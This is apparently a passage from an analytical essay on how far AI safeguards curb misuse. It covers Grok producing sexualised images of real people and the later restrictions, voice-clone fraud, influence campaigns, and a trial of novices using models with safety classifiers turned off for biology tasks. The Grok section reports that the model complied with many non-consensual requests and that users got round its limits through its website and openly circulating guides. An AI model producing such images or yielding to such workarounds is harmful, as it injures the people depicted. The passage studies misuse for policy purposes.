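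X then restored, in stages, some of the barriers to making sexualized images with Grok. On 8 January it limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. In mid-January, X said it would stop the account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

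Some misuse continued on xAI's other products. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, which examined 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January. The overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, and users could get around the restrictions by going to Grok's own website, without switching to another company's product.

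Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so xAI could have done much better with existing methods. Even so, large numbers of these pictures were no longer appearing in public.

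Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on X between 19 February and 27 March by collecting two million public Grok conversations. About 50,000 of these contained a generated image that they could still retrieve. In 1,526 of those 50,000, or 3%, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. In 57 of these cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so some of those requests may have been consensual.

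This 3%, from March, isn't directly comparable with the 41% of Grok's images that The New York Times classed as sexualised pictures of women in January. The newspaper counted pictures by their content, whether or not the person was real or had consented, while Fontana and colleagues also required an explicit request. They have no data from before the restrictions and say that they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. The best evidence that the restrictions worked is the drop in volume in January.

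In the same data, the 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, or about five each, compared with one for everybody else. The nine most active users made a fifth of the pictures. A minority therefore did most of the harm, but they were persistent rather than skilled, since they used a public chatbot under accounts that X could close. Stopping all 170 would have prevented more than half of the cases, unless they had opened new accounts or other users had taken their place.

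Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a Wired investigation in June found that Grok's website still hosted dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that Grok's lack of safeguards was not an accident. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok. The EU's ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that Europe's problem is a lack of rules, because the European Commission had yet to finish investigating Grok under the old ones. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*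 (The News International, 2026) reports that nine months after it began investigating, the British regulator Ofcom had reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law.

### Voice fraud in private calls

A fake kidnapping call only has to convince one frightened parent for a few minutes that the voice is real, which is too little time for a watermark to reveal the fake.

Preventing the scammer from making the voice is more useful, but how useful depends on how many calls the scammer plans to make. Suppose a voice service refuses to clone voices without consent, and finding and setting up another tool takes $500 worth of work. For a gang that makes 10,000 calls, the safeguard adds 5 cents to the cost of each call. Someone who wants to make a single call to a rich relative has to bear the whole $500 and may give up. These figures are invented, but any obstacle that an attacker has to overcome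 only once adds less to the cost of each attack as the number of attacks grows.

Voice fraud supports the sceptical view that safeguards matter little against determined attackers. Organised groups can spread the cost of a new tool over thousands of victims, and an older open model may be good enough. A safeguard that adds work to every call would hurt them more. Family safe words do this, because they work against any voice model and the scammer has to get past a different one for each family.

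### Influence campaigns

Influence campaigns depend only partly on convincing people that their content is authentic. A fake photograph of an explosion is useful to a propagandist only if viewers think the explosion happened, but a persuasive article can work even when readers know that an AI wrote it, as experiments with labelled political messages found. A network of invented citizens falls in between, because its arguments may be sound but the public support it appears to show is fake.

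The sceptical argument is most convincing when the attacker is a state. States can run models without watermarks or filters, pay people to manage accounts, and keep up the effort for years. The Council on Foreign Relations essay calls watermarking "only a minimal deterrent for sophisticated adversaries".

But attackers who could avoid commercial services don't always do so. OpenAI has caught covert propaganda networks using its models, including some linked to states, presumably because a good hosted service is convenient. A provider that watches for such networks can expose accounts and methods that would otherwise stay hidden. This benefit lasts only as long as the networks' operators think the convenience is worth the risk of exposure.

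Safeguards probably do more against people who make political fakes for fun or advertising money than against determined attackers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, making misuse harder for average users should reduce the volume of manipulative content, but the essay doesn't estimate by how much. Fact-checkers could then spend more time on the remaining fakes. The same obstacles would do much less to stop a capable state from releasing one fake just before an election.

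### Biological weapons

Watermarks and labels are irrelevant to biological weapons, which can do harm without deceiving anyone. The risk from a model depends on whether it helps someone make a weapon they couldn't have made otherwise.

A few determined people almost certainly cause most of the harm here. If 999 of 1,000 people who ask about a dangerous virus are curious and one intends to kill, stopping only the 999 prevents no attacks. But determined attackers aren't necessarily skilled. A state laboratory with trained virologists gains little from a chatbot's basic advice and can run its own models. Filters are more likely to matter against a determined person who has never worked in a laboratory.

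Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models helped such beginners. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

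Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often made mistakes on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may have been unable to spot them.

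The trial is too small to support a sceptic's argument that filters have little harm to prevent because beginners with unfiltered models do no better than beginners with a search engine. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, about 87 would succeed with AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from 46 to 155. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This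 unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it suggests a modest benefit.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete process. Someone who got past a model's filters would still face those obstacles.

The result also applies only to older models. Participants did most of their work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks. Claude Fable 5 came out nearly ten months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.
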